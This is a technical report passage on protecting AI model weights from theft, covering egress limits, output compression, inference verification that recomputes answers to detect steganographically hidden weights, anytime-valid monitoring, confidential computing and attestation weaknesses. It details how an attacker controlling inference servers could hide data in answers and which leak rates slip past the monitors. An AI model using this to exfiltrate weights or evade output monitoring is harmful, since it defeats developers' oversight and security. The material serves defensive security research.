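An egress limit works well only if the legitimate output is much smaller than the weights. Thiergart and colleagues state this assumption and require other controls where it fails, as it may well do for a popular service. In *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, Rinberg (2026) estimates that OpenAI produces about one terabyte of text a day and that a leading model is about the same size. Sending that much text requires an average of 93 megabits per second. A cap of 10 megabits per second would block nearly nine tenths of it, but a cap high enough for all of it would let a thief take the weights in about a day.

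One day is the worst case because it assumes that the thief uses the whole connection. A commenter on Rinberg's post pointed out that this would cut off every customer, and somebody would notice. A more careful thief could use the spare capacity that the developer keeps for busy periods, or hide data in normal answers, so developers also want to check the outputs they let through.

The developer can also compress the model's output and set a lower limit on outgoing data. This slows theft because predictable text compresses more easily than weights. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg et al., 2026) uses a language model to predict each token, so that only corrections to the predictions need to be sent. This reduced the text of real chatbot conversations more than fivefold, or about elevenfold with adapters for particular subjects. By Rinberg's rounded figures, stealing the weights would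 then take five or ten days instead of one. Having the model rewrite its answers more briefly could extend this to 20 days, at least for maths and coding. But a thief who compressed the weights fourfold would cut ten days to two and a half.

The paper's most extreme method sends only ten bits per answer. A small model drafts an answer and asks a larger one ten yes-or-no questions about it. The larger model can determine the questions itself, so only its replies have to leave the protected network. The small model closed 23 to 72 per cent of the performance gap between the two models on easier tests, and 7 to 38 per cent on harder ones. On some of the easier tests, it did nearly as well when it answered its own questions. Rinberg calculates that a reliable version could extend the one day to 250 days, but says the method is not ready for use.

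Whether Greenblatt's strictest version can work depends on the same comparison. He imagined a future model with 100 terabytes of weights that writes a short book for each of 8 billion people. At 1 bit per token, the books would take up as much space as the weights. At 0.1 bits per token, they would take up 10 terabytes, so the developer could send them all without letting out enough data for a copy of the weights. His colleague Fabien Roger got below 1 bit per token in an experiment for the post, but Greenblatt thought that getting below 0.1 would take further measures.

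Greenblatt later found his proposal somewhat less compelling because developers had begun to favour smaller models, although the reasoning these models produce does not have to leave the data centre. Egress limits are most useful for a very large model with few outside users, such as one a developer keeps for its own research.

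## Checking model outputs for hidden data

Egress limits are least effective for a popular service, because its answers may add up to as much data as the weights. A thief who controls the servers can hide pieces of the model in those answers, because each choice between possible words can carry a little information. Hiding a message in ordinary-looking content is called steganography.

A developer can search a model's answers for long strings of digits, or use a second model to flag text that is improbable as language, but these simple filters only catch careless attempts to hide data. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) points out that text can read naturally and still carry data. It proposes a stricter check called inference verification, in which a trusted machine recomputes what the approved weights would have produced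 and compares the result with what the server sent.

### Why an answer is nearly reproducible

A language model writes one token at a time. For each position it calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a program called the sampler picks one at random, favouring high scores. The randomness comes from a seed, a starting number that a fixed formula expands into a long series of random-looking numbers. One common method adds a different number from this series to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. The same prompt, weights and seed should produce the same totals and therefore the same token, so the developer can recalculate an answer that looks random to the customer.

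Rounding makes this slightly untrue. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If the chip adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. Real chips keep more digits, but they add up long lists of numbers in an order that depends on the type of chip, the software and how many other requests the server is handling. The scores therefore vary a little from run to run, which can change the top-scoring token if two are almost tied.

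Such ties are uncommon. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) found in *DiFR* that over 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly on recomputation, and that the positions that didn't match typically had only two or three possible tokens. Rinberg and colleagues sent OpenAI's 4o-mini the same prompt and seed 1,000 times. At about 95 per cent of positions, all the answers that were identical up to that point had the same next token. The figure was 99.8 per cent when they ran a small Llama model on their own machines, so much of the variation seems to come from busy, mixed hardware.

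A developer could remove the variation by running special software on identical chips, and then check that every token matches. However, large services often use several kinds of chip and customised software. Their check has to accept the mismatches these cause, and data could be hidden among them.

### From the log to the alarm

The check starts with a gateway between the inference servers and the internet, which logs each prompt, answer, seed and model version. The gateway also blocks any answer that doesn't belong to a request. The log must be tamper-evident, because an attacker who could change it undetected could replace the record of the answer that was sent with a harmless one.

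A separate verification server then picks logged answers at random, in a way the attacker can't predict. If 1 per cent of answers carry hidden data, about 460 picks give a 99 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Rinberg and colleagues aimed to include 1,000 such answers, for a service that sends a terabyte a day in answers of about 2 kilobytes each. The server would need to pick roughly 108,000 of the 500 million daily answers, or 0.02 per cent.

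The verifier feeds the prompt and the whole logged answer into the model at once, and the model calculates the scores for every position from the logged text before it. If the model wrote the answer again from the beginning, a single early difference would change everything after it. Processing the logged text is also 3 to 10 times as fast as generating it, so recomputing 0.02 per cent of the answers would add less than 0.01 per cent to computing costs, though the developer also has to build and guard the separate system.

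The verifier next adds the seed's random numbers to the scores and finds the token that should have won. It then calculates the gap between the winner's total and the total of the token the server sent, which is zero if the two tokens match. If the winner's total is 12.4, a token with a total of 12.3 leaves a gap of 0.1, which is probably rounding, but a token with a total of 7.0 leaves a gap of 5.4, which is very hard to explain as rounding. Rinberg and colleagues use the gap to estimate how likely rounding was to produce the token. They have a second estimator for samplers that assign each token a segment of the line from 0 to 1 and draw a random point. It measures how close the point fell to the segment for the token the server sent.

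When the scores look wrong, the developer can slow down the customer's account, take the server out of service or have people investigate. A more cautious developer could hold back each answer until it passes the check and generate a new one if it fails, but this would require checking all the traffic.

### How much an attacker could still hide

Rinberg and colleagues assume that the attacker fully controls the inference server and has an outside partner who sends it requests. They also assume that the verification server, the log and the random selection are all sound, and that the attacker can't use side channels such as the timing of replies. These conditions are demanding because someone who has broken into one part of a company may be able to reach the others. The verifier also needs its own copy of the weights, but it only has to send out verdicts, so the developer can cap its outbound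 traffic very tightly or keep it almost entirely offline.

The researchers counted the tokens that the verifier would accept at each position in an answer. If it would accept only one, the position can't carry hidden data. Two acceptable tokens could carry one bit, and four could carry two. Adding this up over the answer gives an upper limit on the data that any attack could hide without being detected, so the researchers didn't have to guess which method an attacker would use.

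The researchers measured the ceiling on four openly available models with 3 to 30 billion weights, using 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. The estimator wrongly gave the worst possible score to about 0.1 per cent of honest tokens from the largest model, so they added a check of how highly the model ranked each token before the sampler added randomness. A token that fails the seed check is labelled "suspicious" if it is among the model's top eight choices and "dangerous" if it ranks lower.

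For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the ceiling on hidden data was under 0.5 per cent of what the channel could otherwise carry. With a terabyte of traffic a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. The paper gives two false-alarm rates for this result, below 1 per cent in the abstract and 0.01 per cent in the list of contributions. If the verifier checks 200 million tokens a day, the higher rate would produce up to 2 million false alarms a day and the lower one 20,000. Both are too many to examine by hand, so the developer needs a way to combine the evidence from many tokens. Rinberg and colleagues leave the choice of method to the developer.

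The ceiling might be too high for a real service because it assumes the attacker's outside partner knows the seeds and the model's exact probabilities. If the seeds stay secret, and about 2 per cent of positions have two acceptable tokens, the ceiling falls to around 0.02 bits per token. It could also be too low, since some prompts may have more positions with several acceptable tokens than those tested. The experiments also left out speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a service in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to accept or reject. Some versions accept any draft token that is likely enough, so the verifier would have to tolerate a wider range of outputs.

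### A worked example

If a service generates a trillion tokens a day and each carries one hidden bit, an attacker can send out a one-terabyte model (8 trillion bits) in 8 days. If the check limits the attacker to 0.05 bits per token, it takes 160 days. The table also shows how many tokens the attacker would need to send a 256-bit encryption key.

| Hidden bits per token | Time for one terabyte | Tokens for a 256-bit key |
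|---|---|---|
| 16 (no check at all) | half a day | 16 |
| 1 | 8 days | 256 |
| 0.05 | 160 days | 5,120 |
| 0.01 | 800 days | 25,600 |

These times assume that the thief receives every answer the service sends. If the thief's accounts received only 1 per cent of the answers, the theft would take a hundred times as long, or about 44 years at 0.05 bits per token. Compressing the weights to a quarter of their size would cut the time at that rate from 160 days to 40 for a thief who receives every answer.

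### An alarm that can run indefinitely

A developer who checks for theft after every answer will eventually get a false alarm. Even with a 0.1 per cent false-alarm rate per check, 1,000 independent checks are more likely than not to produce at least one. Checking only once, after a fixed number of answers, would avoid the problem, but a theft might be well under way by then.

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, solve this with a test that works like a series of bets against the server's honesty. The monitor begins with one unit of imaginary money. Suppose 10 per cent of honest answers contain a certain kind of discrepancy. Each answer with the discrepancy multiplies the monitor's money by 4, and each answer without it multiplies the money by ⅔. On honest traffic the bets make no profit on average, because 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × ⅔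 = 1. If an attack raises the share of answers with the discrepancy to 40 per cent, the money typically grows 200-fold within about 17 answers.

The alarm goes off when the money reaches 200 units. By Ville's inequality, a gambler whose bets aren't favourable has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 200. The developer can therefore check the total after every answer and stop at any time. Adding 0.5 per cent for the chance of having misjudged the honest rate brings the probability of ever raising a false alarm to at most 1 per cent.

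A differing token alone is weak evidence of hidden data, because between 41 and 87 per cent of honest answers contained at least one when recomputed. The researchers instead recorded how far ahead the correct token had been, since rounding rarely overturns a large lead. They ran seven sets of the monitor's bets on these discrepancies, each with a different minimum lead, and averaged the resulting balances.

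The experiments tested four models against two simulated attackers, one who didn't know the seeds and one who did. Each setting used 1,000 sequences of 250 answers, drawn repeatedly from the same 250 test answers. The figures in brackets are hidden bits per token.

| Model | Honest tokens that differ | Seeds unknown: median answers before alarm | Seeds known: slowest leak detected | Middle | Fastest |
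|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 6 | 0% (0.007) | 46% (0.018) | 100% (0.036) |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 9 | 6% (0.010) | 100% (0.026) | 100% (0.047) |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 10 | 0% (0.010) | 0% (0.024) | 2% (0.046) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 14 | 0% (0.007) | 0% (0.017) | 0% (0.030) |

The test detected the attacker without the seeds in every sequence and never raised a false alarm. For comparison, the researchers set an alarm to go off at the first token that Rinberg and colleagues' method labels dangerous. It went off in every honest sequence and missed every attack by someone without the seeds. The comparison is harsh, because Rinberg and colleagues had not proposed their method as an alarm, but it shows why a developer can't act on single tokens.

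The test often failed to detect the attacker who knew the seeds. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that it missed some leaks of a few hundredths of a bit per token within 250 answers. It did worst on two mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token. A tiny rounding difference may change which part these models use, and so affect the scores more. The researchers treat this as a hypothesis, since they tested too few models (four) to rule out other differences between them.

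At 0.03 bits per token, stealing a terabyte would take hundreds of billions of answers of the length tested, far more than 250, so the monitor would have much more data. But more answers only help if the attack produces discrepancies more often than the monitor's estimate for honest traffic. The researchers made that estimate deliberately cautious and based it on 125 answers per model. With a sample that small, the monitor has to allow for a discrepancy in up to 5.6 per cent of honest answers, even if it never occurred in the sample. With 10,000 answers, the allowance would be 0.07 per cent. A large developer could easily collect that many, so the results may understate how well the test would work in practice.

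The developer has to measure honest traffic while the servers are known to be clean, or an attack already under way will be counted as normal. The developer may need to take new measurements after a new chip, a software update or a change in what customers ask. The 1 per cent guarantee doesn't hold if honest traffic has changed since the last measurements.

### Why small secrets remain exposed

Like an egress limit, this check slows the theft of a large file but does little to protect a small one. In the tests on Qwen3-30B-A3B, the fastest undetected leak could have carried about 2,100 bits in 250 answers, enough for eight 256-bit keys. Even when the check raises an alarm, it may be too late. The attacker without the seeds set off the alarm after a median of 14 answers on that model, and could have leaked about 470 bits by then. Random sampling makes a late alarm more likely, because a verifier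 that examines one answer in 5,000 will probably not examine any of those 14.

If a thief already has an encrypted copy of the weights, changing a stolen key protects only new copies. It is safer to keep keys in hardware that lets the inference server use them but not read them. Adapters are larger than keys but smaller than the full weights. At 0.05 hidden bits per token, leaking a 100-megabyte adapter would take 16 billion tokens, which a service that writes a trillion tokens a day produces in about 23 minutes.

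Developers can also withhold the model's probabilities for the most likely tokens, which the attacker's partner needed in both simulated attacks. Anthropic's interface doesn't offer these probabilities, and Google has marked the option as deprecated for Gemini 3.x. Withholding them would stop those two attacks, but Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues expect that a slower attack could work without them.

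Recomputation can't detect hidden data that the approved model would write. If the weights and the prompt lead the model to put a secret into its answer, the trusted copy will produce the same answer.

### Anthropic's prototype

Anthropic has built a prototype version of this check for its own service, though mainly to confirm that each output comes from the intended set of weights. It feared that sophisticated attackers might secretly modify a model after training, to sabotage the company's work or use the model for their own ends. Anthropic met the deadline it had set of 30 September 2026. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the prototype runs on production inference, the systems that answer real customers.

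Karvonen and colleagues compared tokens and could almost always tell within 300 of them whether a server had replaced a model with a version compressed to 4 bits per weight. Two tokens were enough if the server also sent a short fingerprint of the model's internal calculations. The fingerprint shows only that the right model processed the text, not that the sampler chose it properly, so a developer looking for hidden data still has to check the tokens against the seed.

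The company first called the project "provable inference" and now prefers "inference verification", because there are several ways to get high assurance. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a May meeting hosted by the research groups FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, compares recomputation with two of them, attestation and zero-knowledge proofs. In attestation, a chip signs a statement of what it is running, so the developer has to trust the chip's maker. A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a calculation was done correctly, and anyone can check it without seeing the weights. Zero-knowledge proofs need the least trust but the most computing. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that took about 44 minutes per token for a model with 7 billion weights, though researchers at the workshop reported rapid progress.

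While building the prototype, Anthropic also began signing all of its internal token traffic, which lets the next system in the chain detect altered tokens. This has caught one "extremely rare, benign integrity glitch". Signing doesn't replace recomputation, because an attacker who controls a server that signs its own output can probably get false tokens signed.

Such checks can also catch faults, which gives developers a reason to run them even if no one tries to steal the weights. In 2025 Anthropic disclosed a bug that had kept its service from choosing the most likely tokens, so that some answers to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters. The bug went unnoticed for weeks. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a milder fault on a small Llama model, in which the sampler ignored the model's scores 1 per cent of the time. They could usually detect it from a few thousand tokens or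 fewer.

Anthropic has not published how much of its traffic the prototype checks, how often it raises false alarms or how much hidden data could get past it. Keri Warr, an Anthropic employee, co-wrote all three research papers, but the company has not said whether the prototype uses their methods. Keeping the logs may also be difficult, because Anthropic promises many customers that it won't retain their data, and a verifier needs each sampled prompt and answer at least until the recomputation is finished.

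## Confidential computing: keeping weights encrypted while they are used

Encryption on disk stops protecting the weights once a server decrypts them to run the model. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on data that stays encrypted, but *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, notes that it is not yet fast enough for large models. On an ordinary server, the operating system can therefore read the decrypted weights, as can the cloud company's hypervisor (the software that divides a machine among customers) and any intruder who takes over either.

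Confidential computing keeps the decrypted weights inside a protected part of the processor called a trusted execution environment (TEE). It is designed to protect them even if an attacker controls everything outside the TEE. The hardware has to enforce the TEE's boundary, because anyone who controls the operating system could switch off protection enforced only by software. Confidential computing also turns off debugging tools that could reveal what the processor is doing.

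If confidential computing works, it largely settles the argument over whether cloud staff count as insiders, because Amazon, Google or Microsoft would still run the machines but their employees could not read the weights. RAND strongly recommends it for SL4 and SL5, where hardware is available. It adds that the trusted execution environment (TEE) must resist physical attack, the encryption key must be generated and kept inside the TEE, and auditors must check that the TEE's code cannot leak the weights.

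### A session from start to finish

Before the session, the developer encrypts the weights with a data key and puts the file in ordinary cloud storage. The developer also encrypts the data key with a second key, which only a key service holds.

When the server starts, a program built into the processor hashes the first piece of firmware before running it. That firmware hashes the next piece, and so on up to the program that will load the model. At each step the processor hashes the new hash together with the previous result. The final value, called a measurement, depends on every component and on their order, so an attacker can't load an altered component and then restore the expected value.

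The loading program then generates a new key pair inside the TEE. The processor puts the public key and the measurements into an attestation and signs it with the chip's own private key. Certificates link that private key to the chip's manufacturer. The server sends the attestation and the encrypted data key to the key service.

The key service checks the certificates and the signature, and compares the measurements with a list of approved software. It should also refuse a TEE running in debug mode, which lets an outsider watch the program. If everything matches, the service decrypts the data key, re-encrypts it with the public key from the attestation, and sends it back. A thief who copies the attestation and resubmits it will get a reply they can't decrypt, because the matching private key never leaves the TEE.

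The loading program can now decrypt the weights. On an NVIDIA system, it does this in the CPU's protected memory, encrypts the weights again with a key it shares with the GPU, and sends them to the GPU, which decrypts them into its own protected memory and starts answering requests. The checking party also needs proof that the GPU is genuine. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), it verifies a report from the GPU together with the one from the CPU, and the GPU releases its session keys only if the check succeeds.

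This process greatly reduces the number of people who can reach the weights, but several parties can still give them away.

| Step | Who could still expose the weights |
|---|---|
| Building the loading program | Anyone who controls the build machines or supplies the software libraries |
| Measuring and signing | The chip's manufacturer, or a thief with its signing keys |
| Releasing the key | Anyone who can change the key service's list of approved software |
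| Passing the weights to the GPU | The makers of the CPU and the GPU, through a flaw in either |
| Connecting several GPUs | The cloud company, if it controls the connections |
| Answering requests | The loading program's authors, through a bug that lets an attacker in |

The loading program contains no secrets, so all parties can inspect its source code. But whoever compiles it could add a line that sends out the weights. One remedy is a reproducible build, in which everyone who compiles the same source gets an identical file. The developer and the cloud company can each compile the program and compare the results.

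### Where to keep the key

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for the key service. The most convenient is the cloud company's own service, which may already be able to check attestations. But a thief who takes over the developer's administrator account on that cloud can edit the policy, give themselves permission to decrypt, and download the weights without going through a TEE. The cloud company could also bypass the policy, which would defeat much of the purpose of confidential computing.

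A developer can instead run the service on its own machines. The cloud company then can't edit the policy, but the developer has to protect the keys itself and write software that checks attestations correctly. A mistake in that software could let a malicious program pass the check.

The third choice is to run the key service inside the TEE, so the key never leaves protected hardware. RAND's conditions for SL4 and SL5 effectively require this. But some TEEs have no permanent storage, so they lose the key when the machine restarts. Keeping one TEE running at all times avoids this problem but complicates the system.

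The developer also has to remove retired versions from the list of approved software, especially those with known flaws. Suppose researchers find a flaw in version 1 of the loading program and the developer installs version 2. If version 1 stays on the list, an attacker can start it, obtain the key through the normal process and then exploit the flaw.

Confidential computing does not protect copies of the weights outside the system. Most developers train a model first and encrypt it for confidential inference afterwards, which leaves a readable copy on the training machines. The developer can destroy that copy immediately or train the model inside TEEs from the start. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that, for the most dangerous models, even the developer might have no direct access to the weights.

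### Joining a CPU to a GPU

A CPU TEE alone can't protect a large model, because the calculations run on GPUs or similar accelerators. If the accelerator has no protection of its own, the developer can allow only the CPU's TEE to access it. The data still crosses the connection between them unencrypted, so this arrangement is more exposed to side channels and other attacks.

NVIDIA's Hopper-generation H100 was the first commercial GPU with built-in confidential computing, according to *PipeLLM* (2024). The design uses one TEE on the CPU and another on the GPU. Neither can read the other's memory directly, so they exchange encrypted data through a shared area. The host can access this area but can't decrypt the data.

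The weights may not be encrypted once they reach the GPU. Asad and Grunseid describe GPU memory as encrypted, but Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, report that it is protected by a firewall that blocks outside access. Their measurements fit this account, since a chain of 96,000 matrix multiplications on a Blackwell GPU took only 0.12 per cent longer in confidential mode. A firewall stops a hostile operating system, but anyone who found a way to physically read the memory chips would get usable weights.

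Large models need several GPUs. On NVIDIA's Hopper generation, one customer takes all the connected GPUs, and the protection relies on nobody else sharing the links between them. The Blackwell generation encrypts traffic on these links, so a cloud company can divide a server into protected groups of one, two, four or eight GPUs. Yin and Wang ran two customers' confidential workloads side by side on one server, and each customer could see only its own GPUs.

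Yin and Wang also found that the customer can check the attestations of the CPU and each GPU but can't check the software that controls the connections between GPUs, or its settings. This software belongs to the cloud company. It decides which GPUs can communicate and sets the routes between them. Yin and Wang suggest moving it into a TEE that can produce its own attestation. In January 2026 NVIDIA announced that its next generation, Vera Rubin, would extend confidential computing to a full rack of 72 GPUs, which makes control of the connections between GPUs even more important.

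Outsiders can verify only part of NVIDIA's design. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), an independent study, reports that most of the components are closed, so the researchers had to intercept the exchanges between them to learn how the system works. They reported their security findings to NVIDIA before publication.

### Services built to protect users' data

Apple and Google use the same methods mainly to keep users' requests private. Apple launched Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to run AI models on servers with its own chips. An iPhone sends its request only to a server whose attested software appears in a public log, which outside researchers can inspect. Google followed in November 2025 with Private AI Compute, which runs its Gemini models on Google's own accelerators. Each company owns both the models and the servers, so only the users need protection from the operator.

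Cohere's *Security Model* describes Model Vault Encrypted, a service for business customers that is similarly meant to prevent even the company running the infrastructure from reading prompts and answers.

The same boundary can protect weights. The online essay *private ai clouds are the future of inference* points out that if a company's servers decrypt the weights only inside the TEE, a thief has to break the same protections that guard users' requests. The essay puts the chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch such services by mid-2027 at about 70 per cent. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, which announced the work with Pattern Labs, gives weight security as one of two main reasons for adopting the technology.

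Protecting users' privacy can conflict with protecting weights, because checking outputs for stolen weights requires logs that the provider of a private service may promise not to keep. A developer that wants to protect both would have to run those checks inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) as well.

### What the protection costs

Published measurements of how much confidential computing slows GPUs cover the range from 3 to 35 per cent, even on the same generation of hardware. A developer that needs 10,000 GPUs to serve its customers would need about 300 more if the slowdown were 3 per cent, and more than 5,000 more if it were 35 per cent.

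| Hardware and task | Loss of speed | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| One B300, requests arriving at a modest rate | 1% | Yin and Wang |
| One B300, dense models under heavy load | 13–14% | Yin and Wang |
| One B300, mixture-of-experts models under heavy load | 25–28% | Yin and Wang |
| One B200, standard software | 34–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| One B200, modified software | usually about 1%, at worst 6.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
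| Four B200s, modified software | 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s, modified software | about 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s, training | 10–13% | Asad and Grunseid |

The B200 and B300, both Blackwell GPUs, calculate at nearly full speed in confidential mode, and the delay comes from communication. Asad and Grunseid found that each command from the CPU to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer. One common program sent about 185 commands for every step of text generation, which added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5. Bundling the commands removes most of the delay. Serving more customers at once also helps, because each step then does more work for the same delay.

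Yin and Wang blame small data transfers instead. Ordinary software prepares the next step while the results of the last one are still in transit. In confidential mode these transfers have to wait for one another, so trying to overlap them wastes time. Changing one setting to stop the overlap recovered 57 per cent of the lost speed on a dense model. The two papers used different models and software, so each explanation may be right for its own case. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites earlier work on Hopper that also identified transfers between the CPU and GPU as an important source of overhead.

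The relative loss is larger on faster GPUs. With the same software, Yin and Wang measured a loss of about 10 per cent on a slower Blackwell card and 26 per cent on the B300, because the B300 speeds up calculations but not transfers. By rewriting the loader, they also cut the time to load a model with 120 billion weights from 287 seconds with standard software to 8.4 seconds.

Encrypting the traffic between GPUs causes a slowdown that software can't fully eliminate. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, it slowed the links by 10 to 18 per cent. The effect on customers depended on the task. On eight GPUs, performance fell by 14 per cent for answers of 256 tokens but only a few per cent for answers of 2,048 tokens, because the GPUs exchange most data while reading the prompt. During training, GPUs exchange data constantly, so a 90-day run would take roughly 100 days.

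Given these results, overhead is a weak objection to confidential inference on one server, provided that the developer can modify the software. The results are much less informative about training a leading model, which takes thousands of GPUs in many servers. Neither paper measured traffic between servers, and Asad and Grunseid expect confidential computing to be harder across multiple servers. Both teams work for companies in the confidential-computing business, and Yin and Wang ran most of their B300 tests only once. Neither paper tested whether the protection can withstand an attack.

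### What SL5 would still require

The draft SL5 standard calls for accelerators that protect a model even if an attacker controls the host, intercepts the connections or physically attacks the hardware. Thiergart and colleagues conclude that current commercial products do not meet this requirement.

NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs rely on the CPU's trusted execution environment to isolate the GPU's memory and verify the code that runs there. The weights also pass through the CPU in readable form on their way to the GPU. A flaw in an Intel or AMD processor could therefore expose the model no matter how secure the GPU is.

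Chip makers do not promise that trusted execution environments (TEEs) will stop physical attacks. This is a serious omission for weights in a rented data centre, where technicians can open the machines. Researchers with physical access have already broken commercial TEEs, so machines that use them still need guards and locked cages.

An attacker could also misuse code that the developer has approved. Running a model requires one program that copies numbers between parts of the GPU's memory and another that sends finished answers to the host. Both are harmless in normal use, but an attacker who can choose the order in which they run and the memory addresses they use could copy a block of weights into the area for answers and then send it out. Each program would still have a valid signature, because the signature covers its code, not how it is combined with other programs. Thiergart and colleagues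 call this a composition attack, and current products have no mechanism to prevent it.

*Ascend-CC* (2024) proposes a research design to address both the reliance on the CPU and the misuse of approved code. The accelerator itself controls access to its memory and refuses the host's requests for access. The model's owner and the user each encrypt their data for the accelerator, and the CPU only passes it along, so the design needs no CPU TEE. The host still chooses which tasks to send, so the accelerator's firmware also verifies their sequence. It would reject the copying attack above because that sequence is not part of running the model.

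The researchers built Ascend-CC by modifying the firmware of a Huawei Ascend 910A accelerator, and ran language models with up to 13 billion weights on it. This shows that device-controlled isolation is possible on real hardware, but a leading model is about a hundred times larger and needs many accelerators. Developers also can't make the same changes to NVIDIA's GPUs, because much of the firmware is closed. Thiergart and colleagues therefore urge developers to negotiate with chip makers while new chips are still being designed.

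A developer can reduce the risk of composition attacks on existing chips by merging many small GPU programs into a few large ones, called fused kernels, and verifying that these cannot leak weights, either alone or together. This leaves an attacker with fewer pieces to combine. However, it adds engineering work because the developer has to write and verify new kernels when the model changes.

A newer industry standard, TDISP, would let a GPU join the CPU's TEE directly instead of exchanging data through a shared area. Yin and Wang expect this to reduce the delays, but mainstream software did not yet support it when they wrote. The GPU would still depend on the CPU, so TDISP solves a different problem from Ascend-CC.

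### Why attestation depends on signatures

An attestation is only as reliable as its signature. If an attacker can forge the signature, they can run the loading program on an ordinary computer, claim that the computer is a TEE, and receive the key to the weights without breaking into a real TEE.

Most attestation systems use elliptic-curve signatures. The private key is a very large random number, and the public key is the result of adding a fixed point on a curve to itself that many times. A shortcut makes this calculation fast, but there is no publicly known way to recover the private key from the public key on an ordinary computer in a practical amount of time. A large quantum computer could do so, so NIST has standardised post-quantum methods that rely on different mathematics. ML-DSA is its main replacement for signatures, and ML-KEM is for exchanging keys.

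On 2 December 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. They added that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The same day, the NSA urged operators of national security systems to move to post-quantum methods faster. Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and four other companies backed the call (ABC News, *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems*, 2026).

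The agencies did not name the affected methods, but the NSA told operators to look for several kinds that its rules don't approve, including elliptic curves other than two large ones, P-384 and P-521. Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, inferred in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026) that the common 256-bit curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He thought P-384 and RSA, an older method, might be safe as a stopgap.

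Hurst (2026) was less sure in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, because the NSA's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and RSA and would have looked much the same without a new attack. Garrett (2026) likewise notes in *What do we do with keys?* that leaving a method off the NSA's list doesn't imply it is insecure. The timing also has an ordinary explanation, since a deadline in the NSA's existing rules fell on 1 January (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

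OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed three days later that the discovery was real. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that researchers at the two companies had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. Unreleased AI models made the discoveries, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026). The companies said the post-quantum standards don't share the weaknesses. Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind those standards two days before the government's warning. Independent cryptographers judged that attack impractical, and the companies said it was unrelated to the weaknesses.

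Valsorda's inference about 256-bit curves therefore remains unconfirmed, but it matters for weight security because chip makers chose different curves. Intel introduced its TDX attestations with a 256-bit curve, P-256. AMD and NVIDIA chose P-384, as did Amazon for its Nitro system. If Valsorda is right, the Intel processor is the weak point in a server that combines it with NVIDIA GPUs. The key service releases the key to the CPU's TEE, so an attacker who can forge the CPU's attestation doesn't need to forge the GPU's.

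### Replacing keys that are built into chips

None of those four attestation formats used post-quantum signatures when introduced. In 2025 the standards body DMTF added post-quantum methods to SPDM, the protocol NVIDIA's GPUs use to set up secure sessions. Chip makers still have to build the new methods into their products and issue new certificates. Every signature in the chain has to change, because an attacker who can forge one certificate can use it to certify a false key.

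Keys stored in software are easy to replace, but a signing key built into a chip may be permanent. A manufacturer could issue an update that gives each chip a new post-quantum key, but the chip would have to use its old key to prove that the new one is genuine. Sabin (2026) reports in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that the NSA is concerned that some equipment keeps the same protections for its whole life and may need costly replacement. GPUs bought in 2026 could stay in use for years.

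OpenAI and Anthropic plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, starting with critical systems. A US executive order of June 2026 sets deadlines for the government's most important systems to do the same, with key exchange due by 2030 and signatures by 2031. The two companies can update their key management services themselves, but they depend on chip makers and cloud companies to update attestation.

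It makes sense to update the key exchange before the signatures because an attacker can copy the encrypted weights today, record the messages that deliver the data key, and decrypt both once a method becomes available. Changing the key exchange later won't protect the recorded messages. A forged signature only helps an attacker while a key service still accepts it, so replacing the signatures before attackers can forge them removes that danger.

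Until new chips arrive, a key service can add checks that don't depend on the chip's signature. It can accept requests only over a private connection from machines that staff have inspected, and require two people to approve the release of a key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest keeping the service offline except when a server needs to load a model. A forged attestation would then get no response while the service is offline, and staff could manually check the few requests expected while it is online.

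## Attacks on the hardware itself, and physical protection

In 2025 and 2026, researchers showed that physical attacks that TEEs aren't guaranteed to stop cost far less than chip makers had assumed. Other researchers took over servers without touching them, by causing errors in a GPU's memory. A developer therefore has to protect the machine and the building around it as well as the software.

### Tapping the memory bus

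A processor keeps most of its data in memory modules that plug into slots on the motherboard. The wires between the processor and the modules are called the memory bus. A TEE encrypts what it sends over the bus, but an attacker can record the encrypted traffic or interfere with it by inserting a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a module and its slot.

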